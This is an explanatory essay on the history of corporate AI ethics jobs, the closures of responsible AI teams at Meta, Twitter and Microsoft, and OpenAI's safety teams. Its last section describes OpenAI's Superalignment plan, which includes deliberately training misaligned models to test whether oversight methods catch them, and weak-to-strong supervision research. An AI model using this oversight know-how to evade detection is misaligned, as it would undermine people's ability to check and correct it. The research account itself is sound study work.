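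The last of these may not be a belief. An ethics owner who never suggests withdrawing a profitable product may have no opinion about markets and simply know that her boss would refuse. Banks and oil companies probably have such employees too. Meritocracy is more interesting for a history of credentials, because it gave people with engineering qualifications the standing to rule on harms they had never studied.

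Companies also copied one another, but ethics owners could learn only from rivals' scandals, because firms rarely discuss products they decide not to launch. Metcalf and colleagues feared that the whole industry would guard against the same few disasters and overlook everyday harms. A year later, *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) reported that people in these jobs found it easier to argue for changes that limited harm than for changes that benefited users. They also had data only on their company's users, which made it difficult to study effects on anyone else, such as a passer-by filmed by a neighbour's doorbell camera.

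### What employers asked for

For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon collected 94 job advertisements between March 2020 and March 2022 and analysed the 79 that met their criteria. They also interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. Most of the advertisements were for seven kinds of job.

| Job | Advertisements | Education sought | Skills emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
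| Technical researcher | 24 | Mostly a PhD in computer science or a related field | Programming, research, leading other researchers |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | A PhD in just over half | Some programming and data analysis, knowledge of regulation, bringing groups together |
| Data scientist | 10 | Mostly a bachelor's degree in a quantitative field, with a higher degree preferred | Data analysis, testing models for fairness and transparency |
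| Engineer | 8 | Experience mattered more than degrees | Software and machine learning development |
| Manager | 7 | Often unstated, otherwise a bachelor's degree, usually technical | Business sense, handling competing priorities, winning support |
| Director | 4 | Stated in only one | Strategy, relationships, knowledge of policy |
| Policy analyst | 4 | None stated | Interpreting law and policy, familiarity with AI |

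Employers generally required more skills from outside their own field of lawyers and social scientists than of technical researchers. They wanted lawyers and social scientists who could program a little and analyse data. When they advertised for technical researchers, they usually listed experience of putting AI ethics into practice as a preference. Data scientists were the exception, since their advertisements also asked for some understanding of sociology and AI regulation.

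People from outside computing could enter management more easily than the job advertisements suggested. Most of the managers Rismani and Moon interviewed had studied fields such as philosophy, media or policy and had taught themselves AI ethics. Many interviewees had created their own jobs or were the first to hold them, so no advertisement could have screened them out. The credential seems to have mattered most in research departments.

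Almost every kind of job required persuasion. Some interviewees regularly had to explain why the company should pay for an ethics assessment. The policy analyst said that the job took bravery. Directors were supposed to challenge the status quo while showing a strong commitment to the company's values, which must have been difficult when the two conflicted. Engineering was the only kind of job for which most advertisements included little about communication, perhaps because other people can use a tool without its author present.

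These numbers depend partly on the search terms, which included "AI ethics lead" and "fairness researcher". The search could easily have missed a company that gave the same work to its trust and safety staff. The advertisements were also all in English and from North America and Europe.

### Work without a job title

Many people worked on AI ethics before their company had a job for it. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, excluding people who only did research. Eleven of the 26 were volunteering time outside their official duties, and 14 worked alone. Ten had studied social science, eight computer science, seven law and policy, and one economics.

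In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers found possible bias in a model being prepared for release. Volunteers struggled to fit this work into their performance reviews. Managers mostly reacted to bad press, so some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out.

People's ordinary jobs still affected how they saw the problem. Project managers talked to Rakova and colleagues about product life cycles and industry trends, while lawyers talked about governance guidelines. Their training could explain this difference as well as their jobs could. One interviewee gave better evidence that the job mattered, saying that product problems may have too little research merit and that privacy rules can keep researchers from publishing work on company data. A researcher whose career depends on publishing papers has good reason to avoid such problems,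 even if she cares about them.

Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 practitioners from 10 organisations between April and June 2022, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy staff. They found two ways of organising AI ethics work. In some companies it began with a few self-appointed "vigilantes", as one programme manager called them, who could pick whatever problem mattered for their own product but did so on top of their normal work. Other companies ran programmes from the top, with resources and executive support, but staff had less choice over what to work on. An engineer working on conversation models supposed that the discussion of values had taken place "above my pay grade", because the list of values was already settled when the project reached him.

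Familiar problems got the most attention under both arrangements. Eighteen of the 23 were comfortable discussing privacy and security, which were handled by compliance departments and specialist staff. Teams would deal with privacy first and get to fairness or explainability if time allowed. Privacy was also protected by law, which was a large part of why the departments existed, so the departments alone may not explain the attention it got. Some teams set aside values that they could not measure. Interpretability, which concerns whether people can understand a model's output, had known techniques and got more attention than non-maleficence, the general duty to do no harm.

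Clients could also end a project. One team was building a model to automate street lighting and wanted it to prioritise areas with more crime so that those areas would stay lit. The client objected that people there would vandalise the lights and create a backlog of repairs. The team raised the matter several times, got slow answers or none, and gave up.

Subject knowledge sometimes mattered more than enthusiasm or authority. A participant who oversaw a health model told Varanasi and Goyal that some ethnic groups are more prone to certain conditions. A model that correctly predicts more illness in those groups may look biased to someone who applies a fairness rule mechanically. A general qualification in AI ethics would not be enough to settle that case without some medical knowledge.

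### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how the job limited which problems people could work on. The researchers approached more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, for 30 to 70 minutes each. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Of the 25 interviewees, four worked in machine learning without any special responsibility for ethics, and 24 had graduate degrees, in subjects ranging from computer science to the humanities.

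Ethics workers' colleagues mostly supported the work in principle, but few executives would delay a launch for it. Ali and colleagues call the staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to persuade others to adopt practices that no rule required. For these workers, decoupling meant that the company had published a principle, but they had to befriend people on the product team to get it applied. One ethics worker in trust and safety used to find out which members of a team had the most influence before he presented his results, so that he could get them to attend.

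A director outside the ethics field told the interviewer that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely came up. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Launch schedules were the first barrier. Executives set release dates with investors in mind, and product managers controlled the time, money and staff. An ethics worker who wanted a new dataset or even a fairness test usually had to ask the product manager to fund it. Product teams often consulted ethics workers only when they were about to release a trained model. There might still be time for a small correction, but not to collect better data and retrain. The schedule made it hardest to act on the conclusion that a feature should not use AI, which several interviewees thought was right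 in cases they knew.

Problems were more likely to be worked on if somebody raised them during early design, if an automated tool could deal with them, or if they sounded like defects. A doctoral student who had worked at several companies almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. This approach works for a speech recogniser that fails on some accents, since the customer can see that it is broken, but not for a system that does exactly what its designers intended and harms somebody who isn't a customer.

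Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight companies in 2023 and found that product teams acted on ethical problems mainly when they could treat them as a matter of regulation, product quality or crisis. Other ethical problems rarely got priority. One applied scientist joined a major launch three months before release and was told that it did not matter what he found, even though his company had clear AI ethics guidelines and an established release procedure.

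The second barrier was **metrics**. Technology companies judge teams by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. A doctoral student told Ali and colleagues about his internship at a company that depended on user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. That meant proving a link between the platform and events in the outside world, using data systems not built for the purpose. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, so by default the company kept the feature, which raised engagement.

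Ethics work therefore tended to leave out harms that are slow, spread out or visible only outside the product. It was more likely to cover a gap in accuracy between two groups of users, since a software toolkit can calculate it. Even then, engineers would ask whether they had to reach a score of 80 per cent or 85, and ethics workers often had no answer. The question was fair, since engineers had to decide when a job was finished, but neither the law nor the research literature had settled it.

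Rakova and colleagues had heard in 2019 that companies neglected qualitative research partly because engineering teams lacked the skills for it. The training of an ethics worker's colleagues could thus narrow her work as much as her own training did. Some of the resistance also came from a mistaken fear, often held by product teams, that a fairness fix would make their model less accurate. The trust and safety worker who kept hearing this objection told Ali and colleagues that the fixes did not reduce accuracy in practice.

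Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measurement takes nothing away from the product team. Staff who are good at measurement can therefore stay busy for a long time, even if nobody acts on their results. One company added a fairness score to the system its engineers use to compare versions of a product, but an interviewee said that getting people to act on the score was a separate problem from getting it included.

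**Repeated reorganisation** was the third barrier. Companies that develop software in short cycles often rearrange their teams too. The intern at the engagement company had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Interns usually know little about a company's past, but several other interviewees also complained of frequent reorganisations. These especially hurt people who had no formal authority. An ethics worker who has spent six months winning a product manager's trust has to start again if that manager moves.

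Ali and colleagues do not list the projects that reorganisations ended. From what they describe, the most exposed would be those that need long-term follow-up, such as checking a year later whether a fix had reduced complaints. Short projects that one person can finish are safer, as is anything that staff have built into shared software. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees put their fairness tests and harmful-content filters into company-wide systems, mainly to reach more products with few staff. A test in such a system also keeps running after its author has changed teams.

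### Why objecting was a personal risk

Most of these companies had no automatic process for raising ethical objections, so an employee had to raise them herself, usually with someone more senior and often just before a deadline. Her objection could delay a launch that her colleagues' promotions depended on, and her own evaluation was likely to depend on the same product metrics.

The trust and safety worker had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and then left. He had realised that if a problem came up around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would in effect have to blow the whistle, with nothing to protect him. He thought people in his position were often too junior to be deciding such things. Another interviewee said it was risky to call loudly for a product to be slowed down, because the process made no provision for it.

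Some workers faced more risk than others. A Black doctoral student who had worked at several companies told Ali and colleagues that the people most committed to the work tended to come from marginalised groups, because they had experienced discrimination themselves, and that they felt obliged to speak up more often. Some of the pushback reminded her of racist and misogynist internet forums, but she had to answer it politely because her job depended on good relations with engineers.

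A small minority of interviewees worked under a more formal system. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee then had to approve any product with a sensitive use. Much less depends on one employee's courage when problems are identified through a required form and a committee is responsible for the decision. By 2023 Ahlawat and colleagues described several companies with required reviews. Participants there said that senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question possibly cherry-picked data, so ethics jobs were evidently not always for show. Interviewees in the earlier study mostly wanted regulation, partly to put pressure on executives and partly to get the definitions they had been trying to write themselves. The policy brief from Stanford HAI also suggests that regulation could protect AI ethics workers.

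### Who agreed to talk

All of this evidence comes from people who agreed to be interviewed. At most one in six of the people Ali and colleagues approached took part. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who accepted would not allow a recording. This could bias the evidence in either direction, since people with a grievance may be keener to talk, but those with the worst stories may be contractually barred from doing so. Rakova and colleagues relied on referrals from interviewees, which tends to produce a sample of people who know and agree with each other. Varanasi and Goyal used a recruitment agency and chose only people with experience of responsible AI.

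Some of the researchers also worked in the industry. The 2021 study had two authors at Accenture and one at Spotify, while Goyal and one of Ali's co-authors worked at Google Research. Such connections help researchers get access but may also discourage them from asking certain questions.

The most serious gap is that nobody interviewed comparable staff at companies without ethics jobs, so the studies cannot show whether those companies dropped the same problems or many more. Ali and colleagues came closest to such a comparison when they wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are too few to measure anything, but they suggest that some teams were barely known to the people they were supposed to influence.

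The studies agree closely, although the later ones drew partly on the earlier ones' ideas. People with different training described the same trouble with deadlines and metrics. Metcalf's interviewees were mostly computer scientists, whereas social scientists were the largest group in Rakova's. If training had been the main influence on what they could get done, the two groups would probably have met different obstacles. The shared obstacles suggest that jobs mattered more than credentials in determining which problems people could keep working on, but only among those whom companies had already chosen to hire. The studies don't show which problems rejected applicants would have worked on.

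### Google's Ethical AI team

Ethics staff in research posts were less bound by the launch schedule. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team in Google Research, where staff published papers and had no product of their own to release. Both had doctorates and well-known publications, the credentials that the job market valued most. Their dispute with Google was over whether those credentials also entitled them to decide what was fit to publish.

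In autumn 2020 they and several Google colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and one of her doctoral students. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether language models, which learn to predict text, had become too big. It pointed to the energy used in training and the difficulty of documenting huge collections of internet text, which over-represent some people's views and include a lot of abuse. It also warned that readers would take fluent text as a sign of understanding. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

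The paper went through Google's internal approval system in October, and the authors submitted it to a conference. In November a Google vice-president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had made the decision and what exactly was wrong with the paper. She wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's diversity efforts and telling colleagues to stop working on them. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

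Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said that reviewers needed two weeks and got one day. He also said that the paper ignored relevant research, including newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. He had a point about energy. One of the emissions estimates that the paper cited was far too high for the way Google had actually trained the model in question. In 2021, Google engineers including Dean calculated that it was 88 times too high.

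Members of the Ethical AI team replied that Google did not apply its two-week rule to everyone. By their count, authors gave reviewers a day or less for nearly half of all papers. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. Reuters also reported that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

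Missing references are a weak reason to withdraw a paper, because authors can add them and it is the job of conference reviewers to ask for them. The conference's reviewers accepted this paper. Google's explanation is more convincing for the way Gebru left than for its treatment of the paper, since she had set conditions and criticised management in writing. But managers ordered the withdrawal before she did either, and unlike the reviewers, they were responsible for a company that sold the technology the paper discussed. At a university, the same disagreement would probably have been settled by revising the bibliography.

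More than 1,200 Google employees soon signed a letter of protest. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account after she used a script to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and it dismissed her in February. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company, in breach of its code of conduct and security rules. Mitchell said she had been trying to deal with discrimination. The paper appeared in March under four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with a note that some of its seven authors had removed their names because their employer required it.

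The people Ali and colleagues interviewed came to see the affair as a standard example of what could happen to a person who objected. Google continued to work on AI ethics. In February 2021 it put the Ethical AI team into a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president, and promised clearer rules for reviewing research. In May Croak said that Google planned to double its AI ethics research staff to 200. Gebru left corporate research and, in December 2021, founded an independent institute with money from charitable foundations.

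## The responsible AI team closures of 2022 and 2023

Google promised to double its AI ethics staff while technology companies were still hiring freely. In 2022 their share prices fell and they began cutting costs. By March 2023 they had laid off more than 300,000 people, as Bove reported in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (2023). OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 started a race to put generative AI, which produces text and images, into ordinary products. Between September 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft closed four teams that looked for harm in their own companies' products.

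### Meta's Responsible Innovation team

Margaret Stewart, a vice-president at Facebook (now Meta), set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. This central team of about two dozen people, including engineers and ethics specialists, helped product groups identify ways new features might harm society. It also consulted users, academics and outside privacy experts. For example, the team advised Facebook Dating not to let people filter matches by race, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by PC Gamer.

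In September 2022 the *Journal* reported that Meta had disbanded the team. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, connected the decision with cost-cutting. In July Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had said teams would shrink. Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims and would move most members to other roles, though it did not guarantee everyone a job. In March 2023 it told Bove that most of them were still at the company and worked directly with product teams.

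The staff had other jobs to go to, but it is less clear who, if anyone, took over their company-wide work. A specialist who joins Facebook Dating can object to a race filter there, but she may never hear about a similar feature in another product, and advising that product's managers is no longer her job.

### Twitter's machine learning ethics team

Twitter formed its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team in 2021, under the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury. The team was part of Cortex, the company's central machine learning organisation, according to the job advertisement *META Applied Engineering Manager*. It audited Twitter's algorithms for bias and other unintended harm. Twitter stopped using its automatic photo-cropping tool after the team found evidence of racial bias in it. Another advertisement, *META Red Team Lead*, was for a technical leader who would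 write an annual report on the risks of Twitter's models and help run a "bias bounty", a competition for outsiders to find bias in an algorithm.

No law required this work. In late 2021, Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* praised Twitter's team but said any executive could easily make a case against its work.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and about a week later began laying off roughly half of its 7,500 employees. Gizmodo (2022) found about half a dozen members of the ethics team who had announced that they no longer worked there, and one of them wrote that only a single member remained. Twitter did not answer Gizmodo's questions about the team or whether its work would continue. In an email to all staff, the company said only that it needed to cut its workforce to put itself "on a healthy path".

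The team had expected this and had hurried to publish months of research before Musk took over. It had also been studying political bias on the platform. Chowdhury became a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, but the company seems to have dropped the team's duties. Musk renamed the company X in 2023, merged it into his AI company, xAI, in 2025, and apparently never rebuilt the team.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

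Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, part of the company's AI organisation, had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They helped product teams think about harm during design. The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined what could go wrong with a product. By 2022 it was studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* is the fullest account of what happened next, and draws on current and former employees and a recording of a meeting.

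In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, told the team that pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly was "very very high", and that most of the team would therefore move to other parts of the company. One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company had done to society. He refused, but said that the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would take place inside product teams. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

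Montgomery blamed the schedule for the reorganisation and did not criticise these employees' work. This is unusually direct evidence that competition over a new technology, not their credentials, changed their jobs.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which it had set up in 2019 to write company-wide rules. The main set of rules was the Responsible AI Standard, which lists requirements for every team that builds an AI system. The Office also reviewed sensitive uses of AI and argued for public policies. *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (2021) describes how "Responsible AI Champs" in engineering and sales promoted the rules among their colleagues.

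A former member of Ethics and Society told Platformer that product staff would read the Office's principles and say they did not know how these applied to them. The team showed them how, and it "created rules in areas where there were none". The champions and the former team members in product groups could take over at least part of the work of applying existing rules. After March 2023, however, it was much less clear who should look for harms that no rule yet covered. The Office could write a rule once somebody had noticed a problem, but a designer with a launch date had little reason to look for problems.

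The team's memo on Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, is an example of this second task. Testers found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists, or showing people who searched for an artist a marketplace where they could buy the real work. The team also questioned OpenAI's decision to give users full ownership of the images they generated.

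Employees said Microsoft adopted neither suggestion before it launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo. Both statements could be true, since the company may have made other changes.

If the employees are right, Microsoft was ignoring the team's main advice before it closed the team, so the closure can't explain why the advice was ignored. Although the team was free to study social harm, the memo described artists' complaints as a threat to Microsoft's brand, much as ethics workers elsewhere had learned to present unfairness as a product defect. The closure did make it less likely that anyone would write another such memo.

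### What the headcount shows

Natasha Crampton, who led the Office of Responsible AI, answered the criticism in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, and that the number had grown since 2017, when the company began this work. The final cut had affected seven people. Microsoft had earlier moved ethics specialists to user research and design teams, and it had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses. Crampton argued that no single team or discipline could handle responsible AI alone. Microsoft had divided the work among teams, as it already did for privacy, security and accessibility.

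These figures are fair evidence that Microsoft had not given up on responsible AI. Seven people are 2 per cent of 350. Even the original 30 could not have advised every product team in a company of more than 200,000 employees.

The headcount figures are a poor measure of how much work got done. About 220 of the 350 people had other duties too. If those 220 spent a tenth of their time on responsible AI, the company had the equivalent of about 150 full-time workers, and if they spent half, about 240. The growth since 2017 also doesn't show whether the headcount rose or fell between October 2022 and March 2023, because almost any later figure would look large next to the program's first year.

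A headcount is also a poor measure of what people do. A philosopher who moves from Ethics and Society to a design team can still be counted even if she now spends her week rewording a chatbot's warnings. Her power to object may also have changed. The council that oversaw responsible AI was co-chaired by Kevin Scott, whom Montgomery had named as a source of the pressure to launch quickly. Scott could delay a product if the council persuaded him, but the schedule was largely his own. It would have been more useful to know how many launches the 350 people had changed and how many of the problems they raised fell outside the existing rules.

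Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, had visited Microsoft some years before and thought its ethical commitments were sincere. But she doubted that embedded staff could manage alone, telling the journalist David Meyer for *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023) that the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team.

There are good arguments for both embedded staff and a central team, and OpenAI's managers later faced the same choice. Embedded staff know their own product best, but a central team can compare products and keep studying a problem after one of them has shipped. It may also notice harm that no product group causes by itself, such as the effect of image generators on illustrators' incomes. But Microsoft kept a central office for rules and closed a central team for advice and inquiry, so it wasn't really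 choosing between embedded and central staff.

### Microsoft's arrangement to 2026

Microsoft later rebuilt part of what it had closed. By 2025, the Office led the writing of each new policy, while a separate engineering team prepared tools and technical instructions for product staff, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). This addressed the old complaint that nobody knew how the principles applied. The work had also become more legal. The Office advised teams on legal and regulatory requirements, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI* quotes one of its leaders, whose title is head of "AI Governance, Enablement, and Legal".

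The system was much larger by 2026. Employees planning a release now answer a few factual questions, and software sends them the requirements that apply. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. It also counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses that year, out of about 1,900 since 2019, so the Office had previously averaged roughly 240 a year. A team of thirty using a role-playing game could not have handled this many reviews. In Abbott's terms, Microsoft codified much of the judgement that designers and philosophers once supplied, and other employees could then apply it.

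The numbers do not show how many releases the reviews changed. A case qualifies as a sensitive use if the system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These criteria do not clearly cover a customer copying an illustrator's style, because the system makes no decision about the illustrator.

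Microsoft continued to look for new kinds of harm after the team closed. In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies program to study capabilities that its policies might not yet cover, such as chatbots that remember their users and agents that operate a computer. Microsoft has also written a policy on emotional dependence on chatbots, a social harm that somebody had to recognise before there was a rule. The policy gives stronger protection to young people. The rule-writing office thus took on some of the closed team's second task, although it seems to start from new capabilities more often than from the people a product might hurt.

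### Meta's Responsible AI team

Besides Responsible Innovation, Meta had a team called Responsible AI, which dealt specifically with AI systems. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who helped design Facebook's recommendation algorithm, took charge of it in 2018. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes his task as reducing the algorithm's tendency to promote disinformation and hate speech. He left in 2021. In 2022 Meta moved its AI teams closer to its products, and the Responsible AI staff began to work more with product designers.

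In March 2023 Esteban Arcaute, the team's director, told Bove that responsible AI was still a priority at Meta. In November the company split up what remained of the team. Its final size is not public, but TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* notes that Meta had laid off some members earlier that year. Verdict reported that most of the remaining members joined the generative AI product team Meta had created in February, and the rest went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

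There was work for them in generative AI. Two months earlier, Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) had described notices warning users that its chatbots could be wrong. It also said that Meta had published 22 system cards in the past year, Meta's term for plain explanations of how an AI system makes decisions that affect people. A product team can easily see why it needs a warning or a system card before a launch.

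Meta had put Candela in charge because of its recommendation algorithm, which was not a generative AI product. Other Meta employees dealt with harmful posts, so someone may well have remained responsible for problems with the algorithm. But the reorganisation put most of the responsible AI specialists in a department that worked on a different problem.

That department did not last either. In May 2025 Meta divided its AI organisation again to speed up product development, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Chris Cox, the chief product officer, promised in a memo to give each group more ownership while "minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". A reviewer from another team is one such dependency. Later that year Meta put its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A fairness specialist who followed each official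 move could have worked in four departments between 2022 and 2026, so it is hard to tell from outside whether anybody still does the work she started with.

### Cuts to ethics staff and general layoffs

Companies also cut specialist groups outside ethics in these months. In November 2022 Meta laid off 11,000 people, 13 per cent of its workforce, including all of a 50-person machine learning group called Probability. VentureBeat reported that the group worked on statistical modelling, ranking, efficiency and chip design. A former member thought more than 60 per cent of the group had doctorates. He described their work as "orthogonal to everyday software production", because they invented methods that would help other teams later.

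That description would also suit an ethics team. A manager who has to save money will find it easiest to cut a group that isn't needed for the next launch, whatever its subject. Probability's closure suggests that distance from the product was enough to put a team at risk, and that an excellent academic record gave little protection.

The cuts at Twitter went far beyond ethics staff, and Musk was also trying to save up to $1 billion a year on computing infrastructure. But the same layoffs removed the entire human rights team, and many contract content moderators lost their jobs a week later, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) reported. If a coin toss had decided each employee's job, a team of seven would have lost six or more members only about one time in sixteen. Managers don't choose at random, and they often cut whole teams, so this calculation proves little by itself, but together with the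 other closures it suggests a low opinion of this kind of work. In remarks quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), Chowdhury said that people mistook ethics teams' scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda".

Microsoft first cut the team in a reorganisation in October 2022, three months before the company announced 10,000 layoffs, and Montgomery gave a reason specific to AI products. The later general layoffs affected less than 5 per cent of Microsoft's workforce but included all seven people left on the team.

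Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team two months before its mass layoffs, when it was already trying to shrink, and offered most of the staff other work. When it closed Responsible AI, it mainly moved people to generative AI. Both closures look like decisions that ethics specialists should not have their own department, rather than attempts to get rid of them.

Other companies made similar cuts. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2023 that Amazon had laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service, and that Google had cut some responsible AI jobs. Google told Bove that the claims about its staff were inaccurate and that it was still investing in these teams.

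### Which work survived

| Team closed | Work that kept or gained an owner | Work with no clear owner afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Advice to individual products | The search for harm across the company's products |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | None known | Audits of algorithms, research on political bias |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Company rules, sensitive-use reviews, advice within design teams | Harms that no rule covered, until at least 2025 |
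| Meta, Responsible AI | Safeguards for generative AI products, AI infrastructure | Company-wide study of other AI systems |

Rule-writing, compliance and generative AI product work seem to have lasted better than open-ended inquiry into social harm. A rule-writing office can cite completed reviews and compliance with the law, and a product team can cite a launch, whereas the members of Ethics and Society could cite a memo about artists. They said Microsoft's leaders lost interest in long-term thinking once the race to ship AI tools began.

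But the evidence for each part of the pattern comes from one company. Rule-writing lasted at Microsoft, and Meta moved the staff to generative AI work. Twitter fits the pattern poorly. Its human rights team had its own legal counsel and applied a set of United Nations principles, but it was cut in the same week as the ethics researchers. The closed teams also worked on practical problems, such as whether a dating service should have a race filter. Twitter's researchers measured bias in algorithms already in use and got one withdrawn.

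Microsoft is the best case for comparison, since the same executives kept one group and closed the other within months. But the two groups also had different reporting lines. Crampton reported to Brad Smith, the company's president, whereas Ethics and Society answered to Montgomery, whose job was to get AI products to customers. This difference, rather than the groups' staff or tasks, may explain why only one survived.

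The choice of cases is also a problem, because these four are well known through press coverage, and journalists would have had less interest in a compliance department that quietly lost half its staff. Two of the four come from Meta, and all of them fall within a 14-month period of cost-cutting and a sudden race over one technology. They are good evidence that a company can close an ethics team and still employ many people on responsible AI, and that the two groups may not do the same work. Testing whether open-ended inquiry was the most likely kind of work to be cut would require listing the responsible AI teams that existed in 2021, recording each one's task and reporting line, and counting which still existed a few years later.

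## Dedicated safety teams at the frontier laboratories, 2021 to 2024

OpenAI announced two new safety teams in the second half of 2023, the same period in which Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Frontier laboratories are companies that train the most capable general AI models. By 2024, three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had each divided safety work among named teams, each with its own problems to work on.

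Some of these teams grew out of job changes in 2021. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he led the alignment team. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), that team trained AI systems with human feedback, trained them to help people judge other systems' answers, and hoped to train them to do alignment research. OpenAI soon used training with human feedback to make ChatGPT. The rest of the programme was mainly for models that did not exist yet. OpenAI set up a team for it in July 2023, and most of Leike's old team joined.

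### OpenAI's four teams

In a December 2023 talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry explained how OpenAI divided safety work among its teams (Madry, 2023). He joked that academics respond to a problem by starting a committee, but "in industry, you start a team". He placed the teams on a spectrum, with Safety Systems at one end, dealing with bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, and Superalignment at the other, dealing with bad AIs harming people. His own new team, Preparedness, came between them and dealt with bad people using AI to do bad things.

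Every risk on this spectrum involves a malicious person or machine, which leaves out harms such as a hiring tool that scores women lower than men. OpenAI did have staff working on bias, but it is hard to tell from Madry's scheme who was responsible for it.

Safety Systems worked on models that people were already using. The team's work included protecting users' privacy and keeping language models from stating falsehoods, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. OpenAI could use the results at once because they were changes to a product it was already selling, and each release created more work of the same kind.

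OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on a much more distant problem. Training with human feedback works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they could not reliably judge a system far more capable than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve this. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it with vast amounts of computing power. Other AI systems would help people evaluate its answers during training, while researchers studied how far a model applies what it has learned to tasks that nobody can check. The team would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal workings. It would also train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

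OpenAI put two well-known researchers in charge, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. It also promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. It called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited machine learning experts to apply even if they had never worked on alignment. It added in a footnote that a solution would have to convince "the machine learning and safety community". Machine learning researchers were therefore expected to do most of the work and to help decide when the problem was solved.

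The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, used a weak model as a stand-in for a human supervisor. Researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model usually performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than the weak model but worse than a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. Other researchers could build on this work, but no OpenAI product depended on it.

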